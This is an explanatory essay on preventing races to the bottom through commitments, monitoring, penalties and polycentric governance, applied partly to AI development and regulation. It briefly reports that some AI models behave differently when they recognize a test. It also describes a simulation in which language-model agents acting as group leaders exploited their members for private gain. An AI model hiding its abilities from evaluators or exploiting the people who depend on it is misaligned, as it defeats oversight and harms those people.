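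Now suppose the countries know only that the threshold is between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Once contributions reach 100, each further unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 0.3 to the country that contributes it and 3 to the group, but it costs 1. The countries would collectively like to reach 200, but each would rather let others contribute, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

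Barrett and Dannenberg tested this reasoning in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), with groups who could discuss targets and make pledges before contributing. When players knew the threshold, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse. Players agreed on a common goal but then contributed too little to meet it.

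Reducing the uncertainty may have no effect until the range of possible thresholds is narrow enough, and then a large one. In the example, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width *w*, one more unit is worth 30/*w* to the country that contributes it. That exceeds the cost of 1 only if the range is narrower than 30. Narrowing it from 100 to 50 would change nothing, but narrowing it to 20 would make it worthwhile for each country to help the group reach the safe end. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found such a dividing line in a second experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points*. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was small and almost never when it was large.

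### Promises triggered by a test

AI developers face an uncertain threshold of this kind, since nobody knows at what level of capability a model becomes dangerous. One response is to choose a measurable warning sign in advance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explains it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer that makes an "if-then commitment" promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready.

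Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "tripwire" is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The person would have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model reached that point would have to make sure that determined users could not get such advice from it, and that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. People who disagree about how soon such a model will exist can still sign, because those who think it is decades away expect to do little more than run some tests.

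Nobody can run the real experiment, so developers use easier tests instead. A model that does badly on biology questions probably can't replace an expert adviser, but a good score is harder to interpret because the model may have memorized similar questions. A low score can also mislead, since different prompts or extra tools may bring out abilities that the testers missed. Karnofsky therefore recommends acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is near, and he doubts that anyone will ever be able to completely rule out that a model has crossed it.

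At least for now, this puts developers on the wrong side of Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line. They can agree on a tripwire without knowing where the danger is, just as the players agreed on a target of 150 without knowing where the threshold was. A safety buffer is sensible, but everyone will know that it leaves some slack. A company that goes slightly past the line may add only a little to the expected harm, most of which would fall on others, while keeping the whole benefit of being early. Better tests would help if they narrowed the uncertainty enough. Until then, the agreement itself has to penalize crossing the line. In the ten-country example, a country that gives one unit less saves 1 and bears 0.3 in added risk, so a fine above 0.7 per missing unit would be enough to deter it, even if nobody ever learned where the threshold was.

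A test-based promise also differs from those in Heitzig's schedules because it depends on the developer's own model, not on what its rivals do. A developer that reaches the tripwire first has to slow down even if nobody else would, which is the unconditional promise that earned firm A nothing. Karnofsky's answer is an escape clause saying that a developer may stop keeping its commitments if someone who doesn't keep them is close to building a more capable model.

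The escape clause makes the promise conditional on rivals after all, which is an improvement in the two-firm game because a rival that rushes can no longer count on rushing alone. But the developer has to judge how close its rival is to finishing a model that the rival may be keeping secret. If it overestimates the rival's progress and uses the clause, other developers have a reason to use theirs, and the promises could fail one after another, as they did when C asked for 25. This risk would be smaller if developers used the same tests, let someone else confirm the results, and promised a smaller precaution to fall back on, as B did with its 5.

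## How agreements are monitored and enforced

Outside the laboratory, companies and governments can break their conditional promises, so each signatory will weigh its gain from a breach against the expected penalty. If *q* is the chance that others detect a breach, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain, a self-interested party keeps its promise when *qF* is greater than *G*.

False accusations make deterrence harder. If the enforcer also punishes innocent parties with probability *r*, a party that keeps its word still pays *rF* on average, and the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*F* > *G*. The error-prone authority in Ostrom's herding example failed for this reason. Its fine of 2 deterred overgrazing only as much as an error-free fine of 0.8 would have, which was less than the gain of 1 from overgrazing.

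When detection is unlikely, the penalty has to be very large to deter breaches. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran a tree-harvesting game with Colombian villagers who used local forests. In five villages, a rule limited the harvest, and players had a one in 16 chance of inspection each round. At those odds, a fine has to be more than 16 times the gain to make a breach unprofitable on average. The rule worked at first, but its effect wore off as players realized how little a breach would cost them. They ended up taking more than players in five other villages, who had no rule but could talk to each other.

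### Reputation and deposits

If the parties deal with each other repeatedly, they can punish a party that breaks the agreement by no longer cooperating with it. In the two-firm prisoner's dilemma, a firm that rushes while its rival is careful earns 4 instead of 3. If the rival then rushes in every later round, the first firm earns 1 a round instead of 3. Let *δ* be the chance that the race continues for another round. By rushing, the firm gains 1 now and expects to lose 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) later, so it does better to be careful if *δ* is above one third.

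If the breach stays hidden for *L* rounds, the cheater gains 1 in each round and the condition becomes *δ^L* > 1/3. When the race has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each round, the threat works if the rival notices within ten rounds. At 50 per cent, the rival has to notice after the first round. Reputation therefore deters cheating least near the end of a race, because a company that expects its next product to win has little future cooperation to lose.

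Ending cooperation permanently after a breach also punishes everyone who kept the agreement. Ostrom's research group found no case of this among the fisheries and irrigation systems it studied. The groups that lasted usually had monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started very low and rose for repeat offenders. A small first penalty is easy to impose and does little damage if the breach was an honest mistake.

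A deposit is more useful when the parties expect few future dealings with each other. Each firm pays a sum to a third party when it signs, and loses it if the third party finds a breach. This avoids having to collect a fine from a bankrupt firm, but it ties up money. Suppose a breach is worth $100 million and has a one in four chance of detection. The deposit must then be more than $400 million to deter it. If the deposit earns no interest and the firm could have made 5 per cent elsewhere, an honest firm gives up about $20 million a year to make its promise credible. The contract must also specify who receives a forfeited deposit. Paying it to the rivals that complied compensates them, but gives them a reason to make false accusations.

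### Talk and fines in the laboratory

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword "are but words". Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested this in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) by comparing groups that could talk, groups that could fine each other, and groups that could do both.

Eight players divided their tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource whose return per token fell as the group put more into it. The group would earn the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Self-interested players would be expected to put in 8 each, or 64 in total, which would produce only about 40 per cent of the extra income the resource could provide.

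| What players could do | Share of the possible extra income |
|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | At first, even less than the predicted 40% |
| Talk before each decision | Nearly 100% with few tokens each, about 60% with many |
| Fine each other without talking | Higher before the cost of fining, much lower after it |
| Talk, then adopt their own system of fines | 90% after deducting fines |

The figures on communication come from Mestelman et al. (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*. Players could not enforce their agreements. They saw only the group's total, so they could scold cheats but not identify them. Communication still helped a great deal, although less when players had enough tokens to do more damage.

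Players had to pay a fee to fine someone else. A purely selfish player would leave the fining to others, yet players imposed far more fines than theory predicted. Most fines went to players who overused the resource, but a few looked like revenge on players who had behaved well. When players could not talk to each other, the fees and fines cost more than the extra cooperation was worth.

The groups that earned 90 per cent had talked first and chosen to have fines, and seldom needed to use them. Some of their success may be due to the kind of group that votes for fines, so the same system might work less well if imposed on an unwilling group. The design of the penalties also matters. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) report that inexperienced groups created wiser enforcement systems with the help of restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm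 and bring the offender back into the group.

### Punishing only those who signed

Han and colleagues proposed punishing only broken promises, and tested the idea in a model where two racing firms can sign a safety agreement beforehand. The agreement binds them only if both sign. A firm that signs and then rushes faces a penalty that slows it down, but a firm that refuses to sign can rush without penalty. Signers that would otherwise be careful also rush if their rival has not signed.

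The payoffs per round in the earlier example of a race with a large, near prize show why this works. Leave cheating aside for the moment:

- If the chance of disaster is 0.6, two signers earn 50 each, and a pair with a non-signer who rushes earns 30 each. A firm can gain by signing and loses nothing if its rival refuses.
- At 0.2, two signers still earn 50 each, but firms that rush openly earn 60 each. Firms do better not to sign, and nobody punishes them.

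Firms sign an agreement when they gain more from all being careful than from all rushing, and a regulator doesn't have to estimate the danger first. In Han and colleagues' simulations, firms that openly took risks were most common when the danger was low. When the danger was intermediate, the most successful firms signed, were careful and punished those that cheated. When the danger was high, firms were careful without signing.

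The agreement still needs a penalty, because at 0.6 a firm that signs and then rushes against a careful signer earns 60 instead of 50. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher ends up faster. In another, punishing a cheat reduces the punisher's speed to zero, and some cheats survive. Signers can also be careful themselves but leave the punishing to others. An outside institution avoids both problems because no competitor has to slow down to punish a cheat, and it gave similar results. Halving its penalty made it less effective where firms would be better off being careful but end up rushing.

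The model makes detection easy, since a firm can respond to what its rival did in the previous round. It also has only two firms interacting at a time. In a group of ten, one firm's refusal to sign might cause the nine signers to abandon their precautions. Han and colleagues left agreements among many firms for later work.

### Responsible Care

A club can also punish a breach by expelling the offender. The offender then loses the benefits of membership, so the threat deters only members who need the club and believe it would expel them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox studied a programme whose members were unlikely to need it or to believe it would expel them.

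The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the public blamed the whole industry for the failings of individual companies. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 practices. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

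King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants of similar size in the same part of the industry. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme didn't help than that it did harm.

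The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over those years. But non-members accounted for most of the faster improvement after 1990, while members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted more carefully for companies' choice to join. Pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might make Dow more likely to join without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. They used such pressure on a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Members' plants did no better than comparable plants elsewhere, and in several versions of the analysis membership raised the toxicity of air pollution per employee by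 7 to 9 per cent, more than the average plant's improvement in a year. In the raw averages, members appeared to do better, with an annual fall of 11.8 per cent against 2.6 per cent for non-members.

The chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, and King and Lenox point out that an association can do this by changing what people think instead of what its members do. This wouldn't work for a fishery, because publicity can't replace the fish. Responsible Care had no outside certification until 2002, so neither study shows how well the programme worked after that. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from Tuck School of Business, credits King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme, and argues that effective programmes usually need outside pressure and impartial checks.

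### Nuclear operators

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It sends experienced plant operators to inspect other companies' plants. The companies have an unusually strong interest in each other's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney, who thinks much more highly of INPO than of the government's inspectors, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

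A company can't run a plant it can't insure, so losing membership would cost it far more than most breaches could save. INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one case. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book on INPO they summarize, called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

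INPO had several other advantages over Responsible Care. It covered fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so operators could show their methods to visiting colleagues without much fear of losing customers. Rivals racing to release the same product would be more reluctant to do this and might prefer an independent inspector. INPO's own effect is harder to measure than Responsible Care's, because almost every company joined at about the same time, leaving few outsiders for comparison.

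King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to detect a breach and have nothing to gain from overlooking it. An outsider could be a regulator, a certifier or, if enough information is public, the press. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations used inspectors from inside the industry, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act on what they found.

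### Penalties for those who stay out

Inspections and expulsion affect only members, while Nordhaus's climate club would also penalize outsiders. Its members would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his 2015 model, no demanding agreement was stable without tariffs, but small tariffs could keep a large one stable.

In the ten-country example in the previous section, no agreement of more than three members was stable. Now suppose that each remaining member puts a tariff on any country that leaves:

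| Members | Gain from leaving without tariffs | Loss that each remaining member's tariff must cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 3.5 |

Larger agreements need higher tariffs, even though more countries impose them, because their members cut more and so have more to gain by leaving. The table leaves out the tariffs' cost to members, whose consumers pay more for imports, and the chance that the outsider will retaliate.

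The global minimum tax gives countries a good reason to enforce it, because they keep the extra tax they collect from undertaxed companies. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay an effective rate of at least 15 per cent in every country where they operate. Suppose a company based in country A reports profits of 100 in country B, which taxes them at 5 per cent. Ignoring some deductions, the company owes another 10. B can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If B doesn't, A can collect it from the parent company, and if A doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can. The company pays 15 in any case, so if B doesn't collect the 10, it gives up revenue without making itself more attractive.

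The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that did so, but dropped it after the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American companies. The wider group of countries accepted a "side-by-side" arrangement in January 2026. Companies with American parents no longer owe the top-ups that other countries would have collected on B's behalf. They still owe domestic top-ups in any country that has them, and they remain subject to America's minimum tax on foreign profits. That tax is calculated on their combined foreign income, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

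If the company in the example is American and B has no domestic top-up, no third country can now collect the missing 10, and the American tax may recover only some of it. So B again has some reason to compete for American companies' profits with a low rate, but not those of companies based in countries that apply the full rules. The penalty on outsiders worked less well against a country powerful enough to retaliate.

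### What inspectors can check about AI training

For an agreement among AI developers, the hardest part of the enforcement condition is probably *q*, the chance of detecting a breach. A developer's computing power is the easiest thing to check. The largest data centres use enormous amounts of electricity and are visible from satellites. Only a few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can compare sales records with what they find on site. The number of chips limits how much training is possible. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of capacity for 90 days, can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations.

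Finding out what the chips were doing is harder, since the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, check the snapshots against the developer's records, and repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the records were genuine.

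Sampling would catch large breaches much more reliably than small ones. If a developer secretly used 5 per cent of its chips for forbidden training and each of those chips held evidence of it, a random sample of 60 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it used 0.1 per cent, the chance would be 6 per cent. Inspectors also can't sample chips they don't know about, and a developer might spread its training across several smaller sites. Methods like Shavit's would need secure hardware and a way to inspect a model without exposing it to theft.

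A limit on computing power is also an imperfect limit on capability, because better training methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing. Inspectors can test capability directly, but some models behave differently when they recognize a test. It is even harder to judge from outside whether a company has been careful. An evaluator working inside the company could read training records and talk to staff, and employees who can safely report a breach would raise *q* further. Without such access, a promise to take care would need a much larger penalty than a promise to limit computing power.

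## Governance by many centres, and which level should decide

Polycentric governance divides decisions among several centres of authority. American nuclear operators, for example, answer both to an institute they run themselves and to a government commission. Rivals who want to stop a race to the bottom have to choose, for each part of their agreement, whether to write the rule themselves or leave it to a city, a state, a national government or an international body.

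Vincent Ostrom (Elinor's husband), Tiebout and Warren set out the idea in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Los Angeles and its suburbs had a patchwork of cities, counties and special districts, and reformers wanted to merge such patchworks into a single government, which the article calls "Gargantua". Gargantua might run an airport well, but residents could wait two or three years for it to repair a pavement. Problems also affect areas of different sizes. Pasadena couldn't control smog alone because it spread far beyond the city, while a city of three million doesn't need to consult everyone about one neighbourhood's playground.

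Vincent Ostrom and colleagues called a group of governments a polycentric "system" only if the governments took each other into account, by competing, by signing contracts with one another or by settling their disputes in some regular way. Under the Lakewood Plan, for instance, Los Angeles County sold police patrols to small cities at a set price per car on continuous duty, and a city that disliked the price could run its own force.

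Air pollution was harder. A city that enforced strict rules put its firms at a disadvantage against those in the next city, so each city excused its inaction by pointing to the others. This was mere fragmentation, and it produced a race to the bottom. Californians responded by creating county air pollution districts, and the state took on more of the work when even the counties proved too small.

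### The pumping race under Los Angeles

The best-documented polycentric answer to a race comes from the groundwater basins beneath the same region. Elinor Ostrom (1965) wrote her doctoral dissertation on one of them, West Basin, and in *Beyond Markets and States* she called her early work on California's water industry "formative".

West Basin lies beside the Pacific, at the bottom of a chain of connected basins. By the early 1940s, cities and companies were pumping so much that the water level was falling and seawater was seeping in. A pumper who cut back only left more water for the others, and imported water cost more, so everyone kept pumping.

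Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, compared what happened next with a mathematical model by Lewis and Cowens, in which fishers share a fishery indefinitely without outside help. The model depends on five conditions that real users almost never meet. Over about 20 years, the pumpers created a workable substitute for each.

| What the model assumes | What West Basin had instead |
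|---|---|
| Everyone knows how much there is and who is using it | A state agency, acting for a court, studied the basin and identified the pumpers |
| Communication is perfect and free | A voluntary association, with dues and votes in proportion to pumping |
| All users are identical, so equal shares are fair | Costs shared in proportion to each user's pumping or water rights |
| One breach ends cooperation forever | A contract that a court would enforce |
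| Everyone notices every breach at no cost | A permanent monitor, the watermaster, who records what each user pumps |

The contract to reduce pumping was an assurance contract, which took effect only once 80 per cent of the parties had signed. At first it bound only those who had signed, but the court's final judgment in 1961 extended it to everyone. The water users paid two thirds of the watermaster's costs and the state paid the rest. The water users also set up a public district to import water from elsewhere.

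So the pumpers used the state's courts, rather than building their own, to bind themselves and, eventually, those who had held out. As Elinor Ostrom put it in her account of the region, quoted in Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom* (2014), participants "used public arenas to impose constraints on themselves". Without a court, the remaining 20 per cent could have gone on pumping at the signers' expense.

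West Basin also depended on fresh water flowing in from Central Basin, which depended on the San Gabriel Valley upstream. Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, describes how agreements spread upstream. West and Central Basin users created a joint district that taxed pumping in both basins and used the money to replenish them. Central Basin users sued the upstream pumpers, and a 1965 judgment guaranteed the lower basins a minimum flow each year. A three-member board with representatives from both areas oversees the judgment.

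Each basin chose somewhat different rules. Raymond Basin, under Pasadena, had cut everyone's pumping in 1945 to bring the total down to a sustainable level. Orange County never limited individual pumping but taxed it, and spent the money on imported water to replace what people took. It had the highest management costs per unit of water and the largest number of small pumpers. Many small pumpers left other basins where pumping rights were limited, though Blomquist couldn't separate the effect of the limits from that of farms turning into suburbs.

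By 1992, depletion had stopped in the seven managed basins, and the authorities had not needed to penalize any users. Blomquist and Ostrom also tested West Basin's records from about 25 years before the programme to 30 years after it began, and found that pumping had fallen to a sustainable level. But imported water arrived during the same period, so users who pumped less could buy a replacement, which must have made the limits much easier to accept. A technology company that gives up a more capable product usually has no such substitute.

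An eighth basin group, along the Mojave River, tried for ten years to agree on pumping rights and failed. Blomquist traces most of the region's failures to copying a formula from elsewhere or to acting before users agreed they had a problem. Success was also unusual across the state. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap counted 31 California basins where users had obtained defined rights through the courts, 105 with weak plans and 309 with no limits on pumping by landowners. Twenty of the basins with few or no controls were severely depleted. Agreements were more likely where the total gain was large, but they were harder to reach in bigger basins.

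Partial agreements were another weakness. *Collective Management of Groundwater* (CEnREP, 2018) reports that users who shared a basin with the city of Monterey refused to accept limits, so the court process there covered only a small part of the basin. In 2014 California passed a law that requires every depleted basin to have a plan for dealing with long-term depletion, and leaves the plan to local agencies that know the basin. The Cato Institute expects the law to encourage local solutions, since the agencies design their own institutions.

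### Eight design principles

Elinor Ostrom compared long-lasting fisheries, forests, irrigation systems and groundwater basins with others that had failed, and in 1990 she published eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. The wording below follows *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

| Principle | Failure it helps to prevent | In the groundwater basins |
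|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries for the resource and its users | Outsiders take what members save | The courts established who could pump and how much |
| Rules that fit local conditions, with costs that match benefits | Members abandon rules that are unworkable or unfair | Each basin had its own rules, and users paid roughly in line with what they gained |
| A say for most of those affected | Rules lose support or fall out of date | Pumpers' representatives sat on governing boards |
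| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheating goes unnoticed, or monitors ignore it | Watermasters recorded pumping |
| Penalties that start small and rise | An honest mistake starts a feud | Not tested by 1992, as nobody had been penalized |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Small quarrels destroy the agreement | Standing boards helped, though the original lawsuits took years |
| Government recognition of the right to organize | Officials override the users' rules | Courts enforced the agreements |
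| Several nested layers for large systems | One group passes its problem to the next | River agreements linked upstream and downstream basins |

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás tested these principles against 91 studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They found good support for the principles but split three of them into separate parts. For example, they distinguished boundaries around the users from boundaries around the resource, and held that a group has to monitor both its members' behaviour and the condition of the resource. They also advised treating the principles as probabilistic, so a group that follows all eight can still fail.

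Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to AI, where groups may share data, computing power, models, tests or energy. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but somebody has to check, host and maintain it. This makes the principles useful for running a shared computing centre or a common set of safety tests. They fit a race between developers less well, because much of the harm may fall on people outside the group, whereas pumpers who emptied West Basin would have lost their own water.

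### Subsidiarity, and a procedure for defending it

The eighth principle calls for layers of governance but does not specify which layer should do what. Subsidiarity fills that gap by favouring the lowest level that can act effectively. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union turns this into a two-part test for areas where the Union shares power with its members. The Union may act only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects.

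National parliaments help to enforce the test. Each has eight weeks to object to a proposed law and has two votes, split between its chambers if there are two. If objections reach 18 of the 27 members' 54 votes, or a third, the European Commission must reconsider its proposal. This is known as a "yellow card". For proposals on police and criminal justice, a quarter of the votes is enough. The Commission may still keep its proposal if it gives reasons.

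Parliaments had reached the threshold three times by the end of 2024:

- In 2012 they objected to a regulation on the right to strike. The Commission denied that it had breached subsidiarity, but withdrew the proposal because too few governments supported it.
- In 2013 they objected to a European public prosecutor. The Commission kept the proposal, and in 2017 a smaller group of countries created the office.
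- In 2016 they objected to stricter pay rules for workers whom a company sends temporarily to another member state. The Commission kept that proposal too, and it became law in 2018.

Most of the objections in 2016 came from central and eastern European countries, whose companies competed by offering cheaper labour. The Commission replied that sending workers across borders was inherently an international matter. Both sides were arguing about a race to the bottom as well as about which level of government should decide, and counting parliaments' objections can't settle whether lower wages are fair competition. The yellow card requires the Commission to explain itself but does little to stop a proposal.

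### Oates's theorem and its exception

The economist Wallace Oates stated the case for local decisions precisely in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem compares local governments that each choose the best level of a public service for their own residents with a central government that provides the same level everywhere. If central provision saves no money and each area's service affects only its own residents, the local governments do at least as well, and usually better.

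Suppose state A gains 4 from each unit of strictness in a safety rule and state B gains 8, perhaps because its residents are more cautious. Each state also loses *x*²/2 under a rule of *x* units. If each state sets its own rule, A chooses 4 units for a net gain of 8, and B chooses 8 units for a net gain of 32, for a total of 40. The best single rule for both is 6 units, which gives a total of only 36.

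Now suppose each unit in one state also benefits the other by *s*. Each state still chooses for itself and ignores the benefit to its neighbour, so A stays at 4 and B at 8. A central government could set one rule for both, or set a minimum and let B go further.

| Benefit to the other state, *s* | Each state decides | Best minimum | Best single rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| 1 | 52 | 52.5 | 49 |
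| 2 | 64 | 66 | 64 |
| 3 | 76 | 81 | 81 |

When *s* is above 2, a single rule is better than leaving the states alone. Oates's conditions allow for this exception, and a race to the bottom falls within it. A state that relaxes its rules to attract a factory takes jobs from another state, so its decision affects that state even if the factory's smoke stays within its own borders.

The states might not agree to the better rule voluntarily. When *s* is 3, the best single rule is 9 units. It would raise B's total from 44 to 58.5 but lower A's from 32 to 22.5, so A would refuse unless B compensated it. A central government can impose the rule, but it can also choose the wrong number of units. A single rule of 4 units would reduce the combined total to 56, below the 76 that the states achieve by themselves. A minimum of 4 units would do no harm, because B could stay at 8.

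### When a centre grows too large to discipline

Oates's theorem assumes that each government serves its residents. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) assumes instead that leaders serve themselves. In its model, people join a group to share a fixed cost and hand their decisions to its leader, the "centre". The centre can then exploit a member for private gain, and the member's only defence is to leave.

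In the main example, running a group costs 1 per round, however many people share that cost. Giving up control costs each ordinary member 0.6. Joining is therefore worthwhile only if a member's share of the fixed cost is 0.4 or less, which requires a group of at least three.

The upper limit comes from the centre's temptation to take from a member. It can take 0.4 a round for five rounds, until the member's next chance to leave. Because play has a 99 per cent chance of continuing after each round, the expected gain is about 1.96. If the member then leaves and nobody replaces him, the centre pays a larger share of the fixed cost from then on.

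- In a group of seven, its share rises from 1/7 to 1/6, an expected loss of 2.26. Exploiting a member doesn't pay.
- In a group of eight, its share rises from 1/8 to 1/7, an expected loss of only 1.70. Exploiting a member pays.

The larger the group, the less each member matters to the centre. With 30 people in groups of three to seven, everyone can belong to an honest group only if there are five to ten centres. The largest honest group is smaller when exploitation is hard to detect or members are slow to leave. It has five people if an exploited member leaves only half the time, and three if members are locked in for 20 rounds instead of five.

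Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents controlled by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Agents could found, join and leave groups over 20 periods. Half the simulations began with all agents under one centre, and half with all agents independent. An exploited agent had to leave at the next opportunity, though it might be able to return later.

| | Started under one centre | Started independent |
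|---|---|---|
| Periods with at least two groups of three to seven | 55% | 62% |
| Share of members' rounds with exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Centres' share of the gains from joining together | 104.4% | 91.9% |

Several centres emerged in every simulation, but the agents never settled into a stable arrangement. Groups grew to as many as 14, exploited their members, shrank and formed again. In runs where everyone started under one centre, ordinary members together ended up slightly worse off than if they had all stayed independent, because the centres took more than the whole gain. Five pairs of runs are too few to put much weight on the difference between the two starting points.

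The threat of leaving failed because centres could find new members, whereas the theory assumes they can't. A comparison with a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, supports this explanation. Given 1,988 of the decisions Luna had faced as a centre, Sol chose to exploit additional members in 41.8 per cent of them, compared with Luna's 31.8 per cent. Where only Sol chose exploitation, its written explanations were mostly about replacing members who left, while Luna's were about the higher costs that would follow. These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices.

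In this model, leaving protects people because the person who suffers is the one who leaves. But in a race to the bottom, the company that dislikes a strict rule can leave, while the residents the rule protects mostly stay.

### Who should write the rules for AI

Several levels of government already regulate AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which became law that December, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants.

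Subsidiarity favours state control for some of these laws and a higher level for others. A biased hiring tool in Chicago mainly harms people who want jobs there, so Illinois can reasonably decide how strict to be. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, people anywhere could die. Even California's act keeps decisions about that kind of harm from lower levels, by overriding new city and county rules about developers' catastrophic risks.

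The European Union's AI Act also divides enforcement between levels. The Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The rules themselves are nearly uniform, because member states generally can't add their own restrictions on systems the act covers, although they may protect workers more strongly.

Americans still disagree about whether a federal AI law should set minimum standards that states may exceed or replace state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override state laws conflicting with his policy.

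Supporters of replacing state laws with a federal one argue that developers sell the same model nationwide and shouldn't have to satisfy 50 legislatures. They add that a large state's rule can end up applying in states whose voters never chose it. Supporters of a federal floor want to keep existing protections and let states try new ones while Congress decides.

In the two-state example, the best floor was never worse than the best single rule, because a floor high enough to bind both states is a single rule. The example leaves out the cost of complying with two different rules. When *s* is 1, the best floor beats the best single rule by 3.5, so a single rule would be better if having two rules added more than that in compliance costs. For the catastrophic risks that California and New York regulate, *s* is probably large, which favours a strong national rule. But a weak national rule that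 replaced state law could leave people less safe than having no federal law. Whether replacing the state rules is a good idea depends mainly on what the federal law says, so endorsing replacement before seeing the text is a considerable risk.

States can also reduce duplication themselves. California's act lets the state accept compliance with a comparable federal incident-reporting requirement, and New York revised its law to resemble California's more closely. This saves companies money, but the more closely the states copy each other, the less anyone learns from having several laws. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues similarly distinguish spreading authority across many centres from having centres that behave differently. Fifty regulators who used the same test, or asked the same language model for advice, could all make the same mistake.

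Mueller and Yoo (2025) propose a different kind of centre in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They argue that private bodies, in which companies work with outside experts, should write voluntary standards for AI because these bodies know the technology, can revise their rules quickly and can work across borders. They fairly compare this with regulation as it works in practice, and they admit that the standards would not bind anyone and that industry might capture the process. The record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests that these weaknesses are serious when the harm falls on outsiders. A standard would be more convincing if a law or an insurer required companies to meet it.

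### A few powerful firms

Blomquist and Ostrom stress that West Basin's users had unequal interests, and the association gave larger pumpers more votes and larger bills. This partly answers critics of polycentric governance, who often say that it suits farmers and fishers who depend on each other but not the few rich companies in frontier AI. Having only a few parties also makes bargaining easier. But a pumper couldn't take the basin elsewhere, whereas an AI company can threaten to move its staff and investment. If companies had a say over the rules in proportion to their size, smaller developers might also suffer as the small pumpers did.

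Another worry is forum shopping, in which a company takes its business, or a government takes its dispute, to whichever authority is most favourable. State laws can limit this by applying to any company whose product is used in the state, as New York's does, so a company can't avoid the rule by moving its office elsewhere. International bodies have no equivalent way to stop a government from choosing a different forum.

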